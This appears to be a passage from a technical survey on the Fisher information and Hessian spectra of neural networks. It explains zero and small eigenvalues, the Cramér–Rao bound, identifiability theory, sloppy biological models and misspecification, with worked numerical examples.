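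A layer has far more weights than units, so one null direction per unit is relatively few. Two consecutive weight matrices, W₁ and then W₂, give more if there is no activation function between them. Replacing W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged for any invertible matrix G. If the layer between them has k units, G has k² entries, so there are k² null directions as long as both matrices have rank k.

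Attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model, contain two such products. A head compares tokens x and y through xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, so the query and key matrices matter only through their product. The same is true of the value and output matrices. With a head size of 64 and a model width of 768, the four matrices have 196,608 weights, and 2 × 64² = 8,192 directions, about 4%, are null. Models that rotate queries and keys according to their positions have far fewer null query–key directions, because the rotation sits between the two matrices.

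In a network with no activation functions at all, the products account for nearly everything. Singh and colleagues found that the Gauss–Newton matrix of such a network has rank exactly

q(r + K − q),

where q is the smallest of r, K and the hidden-layer widths, provided the weight matrices have full rank. For 784 independent inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs, this gives 7,840 out of 1,794,000 weights, or 0.4%. The reason is simple: however many layers it has, the network can only multiply its input by one 10 × 784 matrix, which has 7,840 entries. The Hessian has a higher rank when the fit is imperfect, because of the residual term. The formula that matched their experiments gives 47,640 here, still under 3%.

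Permutations, by contrast, generally give no zero eigenvalues. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, but it jumps to another point in weight space rather than following a path, so it has no direction at the starting point. The exceptions, where units are redundant, belong with singular points.

For the Hessian, a symmetry path gives a zero only where the gradient vanishes. The loss is constant along the path, so its second derivative in s is zero:

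vᵀHv + ∇Lᵀa = 0,

where a is the acceleration of the path, θ″(0). If the gradient is not zero, the curvature along v usually has to make up for the bending of the path. At a stationary point, every other point on the path is stationary too, so the gradient stays zero along it and Hv = 0.

The two-layer network z = b·max(a·x, 0), with x = y = 1, shows both cases. At a = b = ½, the rescaling path has direction v = (½, −½) and acceleration (½, ½), and the gradient is (−⅜, −⅜). So vᵀHv = ⅜, and dividing by the squared length of v gives a curvature of ¾. This is the eigenvalue found earlier along the direction in which the Gauss–Newton matrix has zero curvature. At a = b = 1, the gradient is zero, so the curvature along the rescaling path is also zero.

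With cross-entropy, adding the same vector to every class's output weights shifts all the raw outputs equally, so the probabilities do not change. Scaling that vector moves the weights along a straight line on which the gradient is constant, so the Hessian H satisfies Hv = 0 for the line's direction v, whether or not the point is stationary. Arjevani uses this symmetry to show that a network whose last hidden layer has h units has at least h zero Hessian eigenvalues everywhere.

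Some zero eigenvalues in computed ReLU Hessians are absent from the Hessian of the expected loss. For example, if x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the loss max(x − w, 0) has second derivative 0.40 at w = 0. Automatic differentiation returns zero however many samples are averaged, because each sample's loss is linear on either side of its kink. As Arjevani points out, Hessians computed this way need not approach the Hessian of the expected loss. The Fisher matrix does not have this problem, because it needs only first derivatives.

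### From exact zeros to small values

Activation functions break most of the symmetry of matrix products, but the directions that were null still have little curvature. Singh and colleagues computed full Hessians in double precision for linear, tanh and ReLU networks of the same shape. Many eigenvalues that were exactly zero in the linear network were tiny but non-zero in the others. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, they reconstructed the Hessian with an error of 0.002% using only as many top eigenvectors as the rank formula for the linear network allows.

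This is good evidence that the symmetries of linear networks still have some effect in nonlinear ones, though only for networks small enough that the whole Hessian can be computed. It does not show how small the eigenvalues should be. Most of the theory on that question is about very wide networks with random weights.

Karakida and colleagues worked out three numbers for the Fisher matrix of such a network under squared error. All hidden layers have widths proportional to M, and the number of outputs C is fixed. The weights are independent draws from a bell curve whose variance shrinks as 1/M, which is close to how people initialise networks, and the inputs are independent Gaussian noise. As M grows,

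- the mean eigenvalue is of order 1/M,
- the mean squared eigenvalue is of order 1,
- the largest eigenvalue is of order M.

In a single layer, the derivative of an output with respect to the weight from unit j to unit i is δᵢhⱼ, where hⱼ is the activation of unit j and δᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to the input of unit i. The squared length of the layer's gradient is therefore (Σδᵢ²)(Σhⱼ²). With this initialisation, the first sum stays of order 1 and the second has M terms of order 1, so the product is of order M. The sum of the eigenvalues is the average squared length of the gradient, summed over outputs. Dividing it by the number of weights, roughly M², gives a mean eigenvalue of order 1/M.

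The inner product of the gradients for two different inputs is (Σδᵢδᵢ′)(Σhⱼhⱼ′). This is also of order M if a unit's activations have something in common across inputs, as they do when the unit has a bias or its activations are never negative. All the gradients then share a component, and the average gradient of each output has a squared length of order M. That gives C eigenvalues of order M. The sum of their squares is of order M², which, divided by M² weights, accounts for the mean square of order 1.

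Karakida and colleagues write the mean eigenvalue as κ₁C/M and, with many examples, the largest as ακ₂M. Here αM² is the number of weights, κ₁ measures the gradients' length, and κ₂ measures how much the gradients for different inputs overlap. The C largest eigenvalues therefore make up a fraction κ₂/κ₁ of the sum of all eigenvalues, whatever the width. As a rough example, if α = 2, κ₁ = 1, M = 1,000 and C = 10, the network has about 2 million weights and the eigenvalues add up to 20,000. None is negative, so at most 20,000 of the 2 million eigenvalues, or 1%, can be as large as 1.

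In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) tested the role of the average gradient. They subtracted from each output its mean over the inputs, which removes the average gradients from the Fisher matrix. In their experiments, the outliers vanished and the largest remaining eigenvalue was of order 1 instead of order M.

They also analysed softmax with cross-entropy, where the largest eigenvalues spread out instead of coinciding, and again put the number of outliers at C. With many examples, however, the argument behind the rank bound suggests C − 1. The average gradients enter through the average of the matrices B, whose rows still sum to zero, so one combination of the outputs contributes nothing.

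These results describe random weights, not trained ones. They are usually extended to trained networks by arguing that the weights of very wide networks change little during training. In a test with networks of width 2,000, the largest eigenvalue of the squared-error Fisher matrix stayed constant during training, while the largest eigenvalue for cross-entropy fell towards zero as the predicted probabilities approached the labels. The theory matched both results, but the test used artificial data and a regime where the network hardly changes the features it computes.

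The growth with M also depends on the units of the weights. Studies of the neural tangent kernel commonly define each weight as a random number of order 1 times a fixed factor of order 1/√M. In those units the eigenvalues no longer depend on the width, but the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the average still widens with the number of examples.

For identifiability, the bigger gap in the theory is that it does not describe the smallest eigenvalues. The mean would be of order 1/M if nearly all the eigenvalues were about 1/M, or if most were zero and a minority were somewhat larger. The three numbers are consistent with both cases, so they do not determine the smallest positive eigenvalue or the condition number. The experiments that confirmed the three numbers do not show which case holds either. They used one output and 100 inputs, so the rank bound alone forced all but at most 100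 eigenvalues to be zero.

### A random network without weak directions

Theorists know the whole spectrum in one case, and it looks quite different. Pennington and Worah (2018), in *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, studied a network with n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs, again with random Gaussian weights and inputs, as n goes to infinity. Without an activation function, half of the eigenvalues (n² of 2n²) are zero, which matches the rank formula of Singh and colleagues. The rest spread continuously between 0 and 8. With a nonlinear activation function, the lower edge of the spectrum moves away from zero.

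| Activation function | Lower edge | Upper edge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 0 | 8 | unbounded |
| Error function, an S-shaped curve | 0.086 | 7.51 | 87 |
| ReLU shifted to have mean zero | 0.267 | 6.38 | 24 |
| Quadratic function chosen to even out the spectrum | 0.923 | 2.25 | 2.4 |

The lower edge is the mean squared difference between the activation function and its best straight-line fit, taken over normally distributed inputs. The error function is close to a straight line over most of the range its inputs take, so the directions that were null in the linear network get an eigenvalue of only 0.086. Singh and colleagues saw a less clean version of this in their small networks.

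The condition number of 24 and the largest eigenvalue that grows with M come from calculations for different networks. Pennington and Worah left out biases and required an activation function with mean zero. With independent inputs, the activations for two different inputs are then uncorrelated, so κ₂ is zero and the large outliers disappear. Their network also has as many outputs as hidden units. The sum of the eigenvalues grows with the number of outputs, so the mean is of order 1 instead of 1/M. Karakida and colleagues obtain the same order when they let C grow with M. Pennington and Worah also average over all possible inputs, which removes the rank bound.

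Pennington and Worah conclude that nonlinear networks are generically non-degenerate, meaning they have no zero eigenvalues. Singh and colleagues say this contradicts their own bound, which has one zero for each active ReLU unit, but the two results can both hold. If n of the 2n² eigenvalues are zero, they do not show up in a limiting density, because their share goes to zero as n grows. The shifted ReLU in the table also lacks the rescaling symmetry that produces these zeros, since the shift does not scale with the weights. "Non-degenerate" is therefore too strong for ordinary ReLU networks, but their rescaling zeros are too few to explain why most of the spectrum is near zero.

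The random-weight calculation shows that depth and nonlinearity do not by themselves produce weak directions. A network can be well conditioned if it has enough outputs, unlimited data and no common component in its activations. However, real inputs are very different from the independent noise assumed in the calculation.

### Correlated inputs

In a linear regression the Fisher matrix is the input correlation matrix, the average of xxᵀ. The two-weight example had eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 because those were the mean squares of its inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal, so many combinations of pixels hardly vary, and those combinations are weak directions for a linear model's weights.

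Yang and colleagues extended this to deep networks with two bounds. The first is an upper bound on the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, of both the Fisher matrix and the Hessian. The bound is the product of a constant, the trace of the input correlation matrix, and a factor that depends on the norms of the weight matrices. Because it limits only the sum of the eigenvalues, a perfectly flat spectrum could satisfy it as easily as a steep one.

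The second bound does transfer the decay to the Fisher matrix, for one layer at a time. The gradient of an output with respect to a layer's weights has entries δᵢhⱼ, and the squared length of δ is at most a constant times the squared norms of the later weight matrices. In every direction, the layer's block of the Fisher matrix is therefore no larger than that constant times a block-diagonal matrix with one copy of the average of hhᵀ for each unit in the next layer. If the eigenvalues of the activation correlations fall geometrically, the block's eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as the same sequence with each value repeated once per unit. In the first layer, h is the input. For later layers, the bound depends on the correlations of the activations, whose eigenvalues decayed much like those of the inputs in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. This is only an upper bound, so the block's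 eigenvalues could be much smaller or zero.

A control experiment in *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (Mao, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the work with Yang, gives more direct evidence. Networks were trained on synthetic inputs whose correlation eigenvalues decay at a chosen rate. When the input eigenvalues barely decayed, the spectra of the Fisher matrix and the Hessian still dropped sharply after roughly the first 100 eigenvalues, but were flat beyond that. With a decay rate a hundred times higher, the eigenvalues kept falling, by about three orders of magnitude over the plotted range. Correlated inputs therefore seem to cause the long tail but not the drop from the top eigenvalues. In the 2016 study by Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, the Hessian spectrum also changed with the inputs, even before training.

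For some of the experiments on real data, the researchers approximated each layer's block of the Fisher matrix or Hessian by combining a matrix of activation correlations with a matrix of gradient correlations. The eigenvalues of such a block are products of the eigenvalues of those two matrices, so part of the close match with the activations comes from the approximation.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) report in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that correlation eigenvalues are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale for CIFAR-10 pixels, text and spectrograms of bird sounds. The text eigenvalues were computed from features of BERT, a trained language model, so they show the decay in a network's representation of text, not in the raw text.

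They also show that a model can have a geometrically decaying Fisher spectrum even when its inputs have no correlations. If the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the model is a smooth function written as a power series in x, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the k-th coefficient is xᵏ. The derivatives for all the data points then form a Vandermonde matrix, in which each row contains the powers of one data point. Its singular values decay geometrically, so the Fisher eigenvalues, which are their squares, do too.

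Even a model with only four parameters can have small Fisher eigenvalues because of the way it combines them. For a cubic polynomial fitted with squared error to inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], the eigenvalues are 1.12, 0.46, 0.079 and 0.017. The powers of x look alike on this interval, particularly x and x³, so raising one coefficient and lowering another hardly changes the curve.

Mao and colleagues think this second mechanism is not the main one in deep networks. A polynomial with bounded coefficients can produce only a narrow range of predictions, whereas a large network can fit random labels, so they look for the cause in the task. This is a reasonable argument about which functions a network can reach, but a weaker one about the Fisher matrix, which describes small changes around one setting of the weights. A network may be able to fit anything if its weights move far enough, and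 still have parameters that do nearly the same thing locally. The mathematical results of Mao and colleagues concern linear models, where the neural tangent kernel is the correlation matrix of the inputs and this issue does not arise. Low-dimensional training paths are a separate phenomenon, and *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) reports them both with and without correlated inputs.

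### Class means and broken symmetry

The sharp drop at the top of the spectrum survived in the control experiment, and average gradients offer a natural explanation for it. In a random network each output has one average gradient. In a trained classifier the gradients also depend on the class of the image, so it helps to average within classes. For any set of vectors g divided into groups,

average of ggᵀ = Σ (share of group) × mmᵀ + average spread within groups,

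where m is the mean of a group. Suppose ten equally common groups have perpendicular means with squared length 100, and the spread adds 0.1 in every direction. The matrix then has ten eigenvalues of 10.1, and all the others are 0.1. A trained network has up to C² groups, one for each pairing of an output with a class, and their means have different lengths and are not perpendicular. Only those that are long compared with the spread stand out from the bulk.

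This explains the outliers once we know the means, but not why the means are arranged as they are. Arjevani proposes an explanation meant to cover the bulk as well: symmetry makes eigenvalues repeat, and slightly breaking that symmetry spreads the repeated eigenvalues into clusters.

For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with 3 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else stays the same when its coordinates are reordered. Its eigenvalues are 5, 2 and 2. A k × k matrix of this form has k − 1 equal eigenvalues and one different one. If the first diagonal entry of the 3 × 3 matrix changes to 3.3, the eigenvalues become about 5.11, 2.19 and 2. The two equal eigenvalues have split but remain close, and the reason may not be obvious from the second matrix alone.

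Arjevani looks for a nearby problem whose Hessian has an exact symmetry of this sort, and treats the real problem as a small departure from it. In the smallest example, the data come from two Gaussians centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the network has three layers of weights with two units in every layer. Without biases in the last layer, it has 16 weights. At the trained solution, ten eigenvalues are zero and the other six form three equal pairs. Restoring the last layer's two biases gives 18 weights and 12 zero eigenvalues, and splits two of the pairs. The larger of the two split pairs becomes the two isolated outliers in the plot.

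When the data come from k Gaussians with random centres, the problem is close to one with perpendicular centres, which has a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues. Moving the centres back to their actual positions splits this group into k − 1 outliers. With 15 classes, the network in this analysis has 1,800 weights, and 29 eigenvalues stay away from zero as the problem grows. The data hardly excite the remaining directions.

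These symmetries come from the data distribution and the network's derivatives together, not from rescaling or permuting hidden units. In the two-curve example, usually no rescaling or permutation leaves the trained weights unchanged. Swapping the two input coordinates, however, leaves the data distribution unchanged, and at these weights it also leaves the derivatives unchanged if we also swap the corresponding changes to the first layer.

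A regression example distinguishes this account from those based on class means. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is the sum of their positive parts. The network has two hidden layers of d units each and a single output. Arjevani finds a number of outliers proportional to d, although there are no classes and only one output. At the best solutions, at least d(d + 2) of the 2d² + 3d + 1 eigenvalues are zero, or about half. Rescaling explains only 2d of these. Most of the others arise because the second hidden layer has positive weights and receives inputs that are never negative, so its ReLU units never switch off and the last two layers act as a product of matrices.

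The proofs cover three-layer ReLU networks of any finite size on these artificial problems. For MNIST, Arjevani shows similarly organised spectra after adjusting how lengths in weight space are measured. The extensions to convolutional networks and transformers are only sketches so far. Finding the right symmetric neighbour takes insight into each problem, and it is unclear what that neighbour would be for a language model trained on web text. The framework also explains more about how eigenvalues group together than about why a tail should be log-uniform.

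### Which causes add up

The exact zeros from the rank bound and from symmetries overlap, so their counts cannot be added. In the classifier with 11 million weights, the rank bound already makes 10.55 million directions null, including the rescaling directions. Symmetries affect the count only when there is enough data that the rank bound no longer forces these zeros, as in language models. Even then, the number of zeros they add is usually at most a few per cent of the number of weights.

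For random networks, the broken-symmetry argument and the wide-network calculation use different matrices and methods, but their results agree on both the size of the bulk eigenvalues and their share of the spectrum. Arjevani shows that the Hessian averaged over random initialisations has an eigenvalue of size at most of order 1/h, repeated at least (h − 1)² times, where h is the width. Karakida and colleagues find a mean eigenvalue of order 1/M.

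The class-mean and symmetry accounts of outliers are also compatible for classifiers. The outliers are large because the average gradients are long, and there are about as many outliers as classes because the classes are nearly interchangeable. The two accounts would conflict only if the number of outputs always set the number of outliers, which the regression example rules out.

The main disagreement is over what produces the tail. Correlated inputs are not necessary for a large group of eigenvalues at or near zero, because the regression example has one with independent inputs. They do produce a long geometric decay in the control experiment. But input correlations are fixed before training starts, so if they determined the spectrum, it should change little during training. Mao's thesis reports this pattern in a wide residual network, whose Fisher spectrum looks much the same at initialisation,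 halfway through training and at the end. In Bauer and colleagues' ResNet20, by contrast, the tail developed during training, and shuffling the labels changed it. If that holds generally, the inputs allow a long tail, but whether one forms depends on what the network learns. The two studies used different networks and different estimates of the Fisher matrix, which could partly explain the difference.

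## How a small eigenvalue limits what data say about a parameter

When an eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is small, whatever the cause, the data constrain the weights poorly along its eigenvector. The Cramér–Rao bound quantifies this by giving a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average over repeated data sets.

### The Cramér–Rao bound

Suppose the model is correct and θ is its true parameter. If F is the Fisher matrix for one observation, n independent observations have the Fisher matrix nF. When F is invertible, the variance of an unbiased estimate along any unit vector v is at least vᵀF⁻¹v/n. Along an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ, this becomes

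variance ≥ 1/(nλ).

If u is a unit eigenvector of the per-observation Fisher information with eigenvalue λ, any unbiased estimate t of uᵀθ from n independent observations has variance at least 1/(nλ). To prove this, let s be the derivative along u of the log-likelihood of all n observations. Because t is unbiased, its average equals uᵀθ, which rises at rate 1 as θ moves along u. Since t depends only on the data, its average changes only because the probabilities of the possible data sets change, and differentiating those probabilities shows that the rate of change is the average of t·s. This average is the covariance of t and s, because s has mean zero, so the covariance is 1. A squared covariance is at most the product of the two variances, and s has variance nλ, so nλ times the variance of t is at least 1.

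If λ is zero, s is always zero, so its covariance with t cannot be 1. Therefore no unbiased estimate with finite variance exists in that direction.

In the two-weight regression, the eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01. With n = 10,000 observations, the standard error is at least 0.001 for w1 and 0.1 for w2, and least squares comes very close to both limits. Estimating w2 as precisely as w1 takes 100 million observations, which is more by a factor of 10,000, the condition number.

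Whether a standard error of 0.1 is a problem depends on the size of w2. It is 2% of w2 if w2 is 5, but if w2 is 0.05, the data do not determine its sign. The comparison with w1 also depends on units, since w2/100 has a standard error of 0.001, the same as w1.

The axis of an individual weight is rarely an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix. For example, the eigenvalues could still be 100 and 0.01, but with both weights rising by equal amounts along the strong direction, and one rising as the other falls by the same amount along the weak direction. Each weight then has about half the variance of the weak direction, and its standard error is 0.071. If we knew one weight exactly, the standard error of the other would be only 0.0014. Calculating a weight's standard error from its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix assumes that all the other weights are known, which makes the result 50 times too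 small in this example.

### Rothenberg's theorem

A parameter value is locally identifiable if no other nearby value gives the same distribution of observations. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under weak regularity conditions this holds exactly when the Fisher matrix is invertible. A 2022 paper with the same main title lists the conditions. The set of allowed parameters is open, the set of possible observations does not depend on the parameter, the log-likelihood is continuously differentiable, and the Fisher matrix is finite and continuous. The rank of the Fisher matrix must also be constant near that parameter value.

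Only one half of the theorem needs the constant-rank assumption. An invertible Fisher matrix guarantees local identifiability without it, because every small change in the parameter changes the distribution. If the Fisher matrix is singular and has the same rank at all nearby points, each of those points also has a null direction. Following these directions from point to point gives a path along which the distribution stays the same, so the parameter is not identifiable.

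If the rank drops only at the point itself, no such path exists. The 2022 paper gives the example of an observation with mean θ² and variance 1, whose Fisher information is 4θ². At θ = 0 the information is zero, but no other θ gives a mean of zero, so the parameter is identifiable. A zero eigenvalue means only that the data cannot distinguish small changes along the eigenvector "to second order", in the wording of *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026). Estimates converge more slowly at such a point. With 10,000 observations the mean is known to about 0.01, which leaves θ uncertain by about 0.1, and reducing that uncertainty tenfold requires 10,000 times as much data. Networks have many singular points, where the usual theory of estimation fails.

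### Three ways to be uncertain about a weight

In the network z = b·max(a·x, 0) with positive weights, the data can determine the product a·b but not a or b individually, so the two weights are exactly non-identifiable. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) point out that no estimator of an unidentified parameter is consistent, meaning that none is sure to approach the true value as the amount of data grows.

A parameter can also be identifiable but too weakly constrained by the available data. With λ = 10⁻⁸ and 10,000 observations, the standard error is at least 100. Enough data would fix this, but that much may never be available. Statisticians call this a lack of practical identifiability, as distinct from a lack of structural identifiability, which would persist even with perfect and unlimited data.

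Discrete symmetries can leave a parameter ambiguous without creating a zero eigenvalue. In the θ² example, θ = 1 and θ = −1 give the same distribution, but each is locally identifiable, with Fisher information 4. *Cramér-Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation* (2017), a signal-processing paper, makes the general point that an unknown scale factor forces the Fisher matrix to be singular, while an unknown sign need not. The corresponding symmetry in networks is reordering hidden units, which generally creates no zero eigenvalues. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent orderings. This ambiguity doesn't harm an estimate that stays near one ordering, but averaging the weights of two networks with different orderings can give a network that behaves like neither, just as averaging 1 and −1 gives 0, which corresponds to a different distribution.

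Zero eigenvalues caused by having too few examples are hard to classify in this scheme. In an image classifier, collecting new labels for the same images removes none of these zeros, because the bound on the rank depends on the number of images, not the number of labels collected. New images can remove some. Whether a weight affected by these zeros counts as structurally identifiable therefore depends on whether "unlimited data" includes new inputs.

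### Does a sloppy spectrum mean unidentifiable parameters?

The main dispute about this limit comes from biology, where researchers model reactions in a cell with differential equations and estimate the reaction rates from measured concentrations. Gutenkunst and colleagues found sloppy spectra in 17 such models. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) attribute to them the conclusion that one cannot estimate unique parameter values, and argue against it in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*.

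Chis and colleagues call a model sloppy if its smallest Fisher eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of its largest. The two-weight regression also meets this criterion. They examined six sloppy models, the largest with 48 parameters, and found all of them at least locally structurally identifiable. One model describes a chain of 14 substances with 16 parameters. When the simulated experiment took 56 measurements of only the first and last substances, the eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude. Spreading the same number of measurements over all the substances reduced the span to about six orders. With additional, carefully designed experiments, the model was still sloppy, but its confidence intervals averaged 4.7% of the parameter values and the widest was 10.5%.

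Sloppiness is a ratio of eigenvalues, while precision depends on the absolute size of nλ. Multiplying every eigenvalue of nF by four halves the width of every confidence interval but leaves the ratio unchanged. Equal eigenvalues don't guarantee precise estimates. If both eigenvalues in the regression were 0.01, the condition number would be 1, but both weights would have a standard error of 0.1.

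Chis and colleagues also designed experiments for a model of six interacting genes, under a fixed budget and with three different aims.

| Aim of the design | Smallest eigenvalue ÷ largest | Mean interval | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest determinant of the Fisher matrix | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 23.3% | 76.1% |
| Largest smallest eigenvalue | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.9% | 57.8% |
| Least sloppy spectrum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.8% | 80.5% |

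The least sloppy design had a ratio 24 times better than the second design, and wider intervals.

The choice of measurements can matter more than their number. In a model of ethanol production, two of the six parameters affected only the ethanol level near the end of the run. Thirty samples placed with this in mind gave narrower intervals for those two parameters than sixty evenly spaced ones. Repeating an experiment multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same number, whereas a different experiment can selectively raise the small ones.

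Chis and colleagues report that defenders of the sloppiness view had already objected to an earlier paper on experimental design, arguing that the model stays sloppy even after the designed experiments and that these experiments need too much data. The first objection is irrelevant for the reason just given, but the second is serious. In the gene model, the best design used the whole budget and still left one parameter uncertain by 57.8%. The intervals may also be too narrow, since Chis and colleagues computed them from the inverse Fisher matrix, which assumes that the estimates attain the Cramér–Rao bound.

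A sloppy spectrum indicates how much data precise estimates will require, but it does not show that parameters are unidentifiable. If a network has positive eigenvalues ten orders of magnitude below the largest, estimating those directions as precisely as the strongest one takes 10¹⁰ times as many examples of the same kind. For individual weights in a large network, that much data is practically unobtainable.

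### When the model does not fit

The analysis so far assumes that the model is correct. When it is not, the Hessian of the loss differs from the Fisher matrix by the residual term. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (Wang and Hao, 2026) shows that this difference is greatest where the Fisher matrix is weakest. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian has no negative curvature, so along an eigenvector with Fisher eigenvalue λ the residual term can subtract at most λ, but it can add much more.

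A six-parameter model of HIV infection was fitted to the viral loads of two patients. For one patient, the residual term in the Hessian raised the smallest eigenvalue by nearly three orders of magnitude. Intervals based on the Fisher matrix were 25 to 31 times wider than those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that samples parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. Intervals based on the Hessian were within 3% of the sampled widths. For the other patient, the correction was small, and both matrices gave widths within about 11% of the sampled ones.

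A second model, of the JAK–STAT signalling pathway, has both an exact symmetry and a weak direction. Multiplying all the concentrations by a constant and dividing three other parameters by it leaves the measured quantities unchanged. Along this direction, the Fisher eigenvalue, the residual term and the second-order response of the outputs all vanished, so no correction could make it identifiable. Four of the seven parameters change along it and are unidentifiable, while the other three are unaffected. In the next weakest direction, the Fisher eigenvalue was about 10⁻⁶, but the residual term added curvature of order 10⁻³.

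That second direction also shows how much "practically identifiable" depends on the definition. Wang and Hao test whether a small change in the data produces a small change in the estimate, and every combination of parameters that the symmetry leaves unchanged passed. One combination failed under profile likelihood, the more common method, which fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits the others each time and checks whether the fit gets significantly worse in both directions.

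The θ² model illustrates what the residual term does. Suppose the observations average m and we fit θ by least squares.

- If m = 1, the estimate is 1 or −1. Raising m by 0.01 moves it by 0.005.
- If m = 0, the estimate is 0 and the fit to the mean is perfect. Raising m by 0.01 moves it by 0.1, the square root of the change.
- If m = −1, no θ can produce the mean. The estimate is 0, and it stays there until m rises above zero.

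In the last case the Fisher information is zero and the Hessian is 2. Wang and Hao prove a general version of this pattern. If the Fisher matrix is singular and the second derivatives meet certain conditions, the estimate moves at most in proportion to small changes in the data and to the square root of larger ones. The size of change that separates the two cases is proportional to the size of the misfit.

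The case m = −1 is also a reason for caution. The estimate is extremely stable, but only because the model is wrong, and the stability is not information about a true θ. Agreement with Monte Carlo sampling shows that the Hessian approximates the posterior well, but the posterior itself takes the model and the noise level for granted. Wang and Hao do not examine how often their intervals would contain the right value over repeated data sets. For a wrong model with an invertible Hessian H, the variance over repeated data sets is approximately

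H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n,

where V is the average of ggᵀ with labels from the true distribution. This is what the empirical Fisher estimates, so here that matrix has a proper use. When the model is correct, H and V both equal F, and the formula reduces to F⁻¹/n.

### Bias, penalties and prior information

Estimates of network weights are nearly always biased, so the simple bound does not apply to them directly. Suppose the average estimate along u is uᵀθ + b, where the bias b can depend on θ. As θ moves along u, this average changes at rate 1 + b′ instead of 1, and the same proof gives

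variance ≥ (1 + b′)²/(nλ).

An estimate that always returns zero has a bias with derivative b′ = −1, so its variance can be zero. The relevant measure for a biased estimate is the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, is a common source of bias. Adding ½γ(w1² + w2²) to the loss of the two-weight regression multiplies the least-squares estimate along each eigenvector by about λ/(λ + γ). With γ = 0.01, this factor is 0.9999 for w1 and ½ for w2. The standard error of w2 falls from 0.1 to 0.05, but the estimate is on average half the true value. The typical error falls from 0.1 to 0.056 if the true w2 is 0.05, but rises to 2.5 if the true w2 is 5.

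The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on each weight with mean zero and variance 1/(nγ), which here gives a standard deviation of 0.1. After n observations, the posterior variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is 1/(nλ + nγ). In a null direction λ is zero, so the posterior variance equals the prior variance. Wang and Hao likewise note that when their own intervals have finite width in a null direction, that width comes from the prior and does not imply identifiability.

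Penalties can make weights look better determined by the data than they are. Among positive weights with a·b = 1, the weight-decay penalty is smallest at a = b = 1. Two training runs could agree on these values even though the data contain no information about how the product is divided between a and b. The Fisher matrix must be computed without the penalty to show what the data determine.

### Non-identifiability and the ability to learn

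Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, argue that non-identifiability, which statisticians usually treat as a defect, is part of what distinguishes neural networks from models that can fail to learn anything. They compare the mean squared error of the best-fitting model with the variance of Y, which is the error of always predicting the mean.

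Their first theorem concerns networks with at least one hidden layer and a linear output. If the mean of Y depends on X in any way, the best such network, or one close to the best, has an error below the variance of Y. The theorem requires X to have a probability density if the activation is S-shaped, and the last hidden layer to have at least two units if the activation is ReLU. The proof shows that the mean of Y differs between the two sides of some flat boundary. A network can approximate a step of any height across that boundary.

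The second theorem is a partial converse for models that are smooth in their d parameters. Suppose that at some θ₀ the model's output is constant, the Fisher matrix is invertible, and any function close to this constant has parameters close to θ₀. If a technical condition on second derivatives also holds and X can take more than d + 1 values, then there is a Y that depends entirely on X but whose best fit is the constant.

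An example of such a Y shows why. Suppose g(X) has mean zero and is uncorrelated with all d derivatives of the model at θ₀, and let Y be the constant plus εg(X), with ε small. Moving the parameters a distance r from θ₀ adds an error of order r², because the Fisher matrix is invertible. The gain from matching g is at most of order εr², because its first-order part is zero. For small enough ε, the added error exceeds the gain. The remaining condition rules out a better fit far from θ₀.

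Their example compares logistic regression, σ(α + βx), with a network that has one hidden unit, γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The input x follows a standard normal distribution, and Y is 1 with probability 0.6 if |x| > 0.674 and 0.4 otherwise, which gives a probability of 0.5 overall. The logistic curve can only rise or only fall, and its best fit is the constant ½, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The network can approximate a step from 0.467 to 0.6 at x = 0.674, which lowers the error to 0.2467 and achieves a third of the possible improvement. A steep logistic curve could also approximate a step there, but only from 0 to 1.

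When δ = 0, the network outputs the constant γ whatever α and β are, so these two weights are unidentifiable. When δ moves away from zero, each choice of α and β adds a different curve to the constant. The network can therefore move away from the constant function in many directions, and every learnable pattern is correlated with at least one of them. Logistic regression can move away from the constant ½ in only two independent directions to first order, and some patterns are uncorrelated with both.

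Together, the two theorems imply that a smooth model that always learns something must violate one of the second theorem's conditions. If it meets the conditions other than identifiability, it must therefore be unidentifiable, but being unidentifiable is not enough to ensure that a model always learns something. For example, writing β in the logistic regression as β₁ + β₂ makes both new parameters unidentifiable and adds nothing to what the model can learn. Permutations of hidden units also violate the condition that similar functions have similar parameters, but fixing an order for the units could remove them without losing any functions.

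The result also has little bearing on the weak directions of a trained network. Chatterjee and Sudijono write that the Fisher matrix of the one-unit network is singular for a wide range of parameters, but it is singular only when the output is constant, that is, when β = 0 or δ = 0. At all other weights the four derivatives are linearly independent, so the network is locally identifiable. The theorems concern the best possible fit to a known distribution. They do not establish that gradient descent would find that fit, or how many examples are needed to distinguish an error of 0.2467 from one of 0.25.

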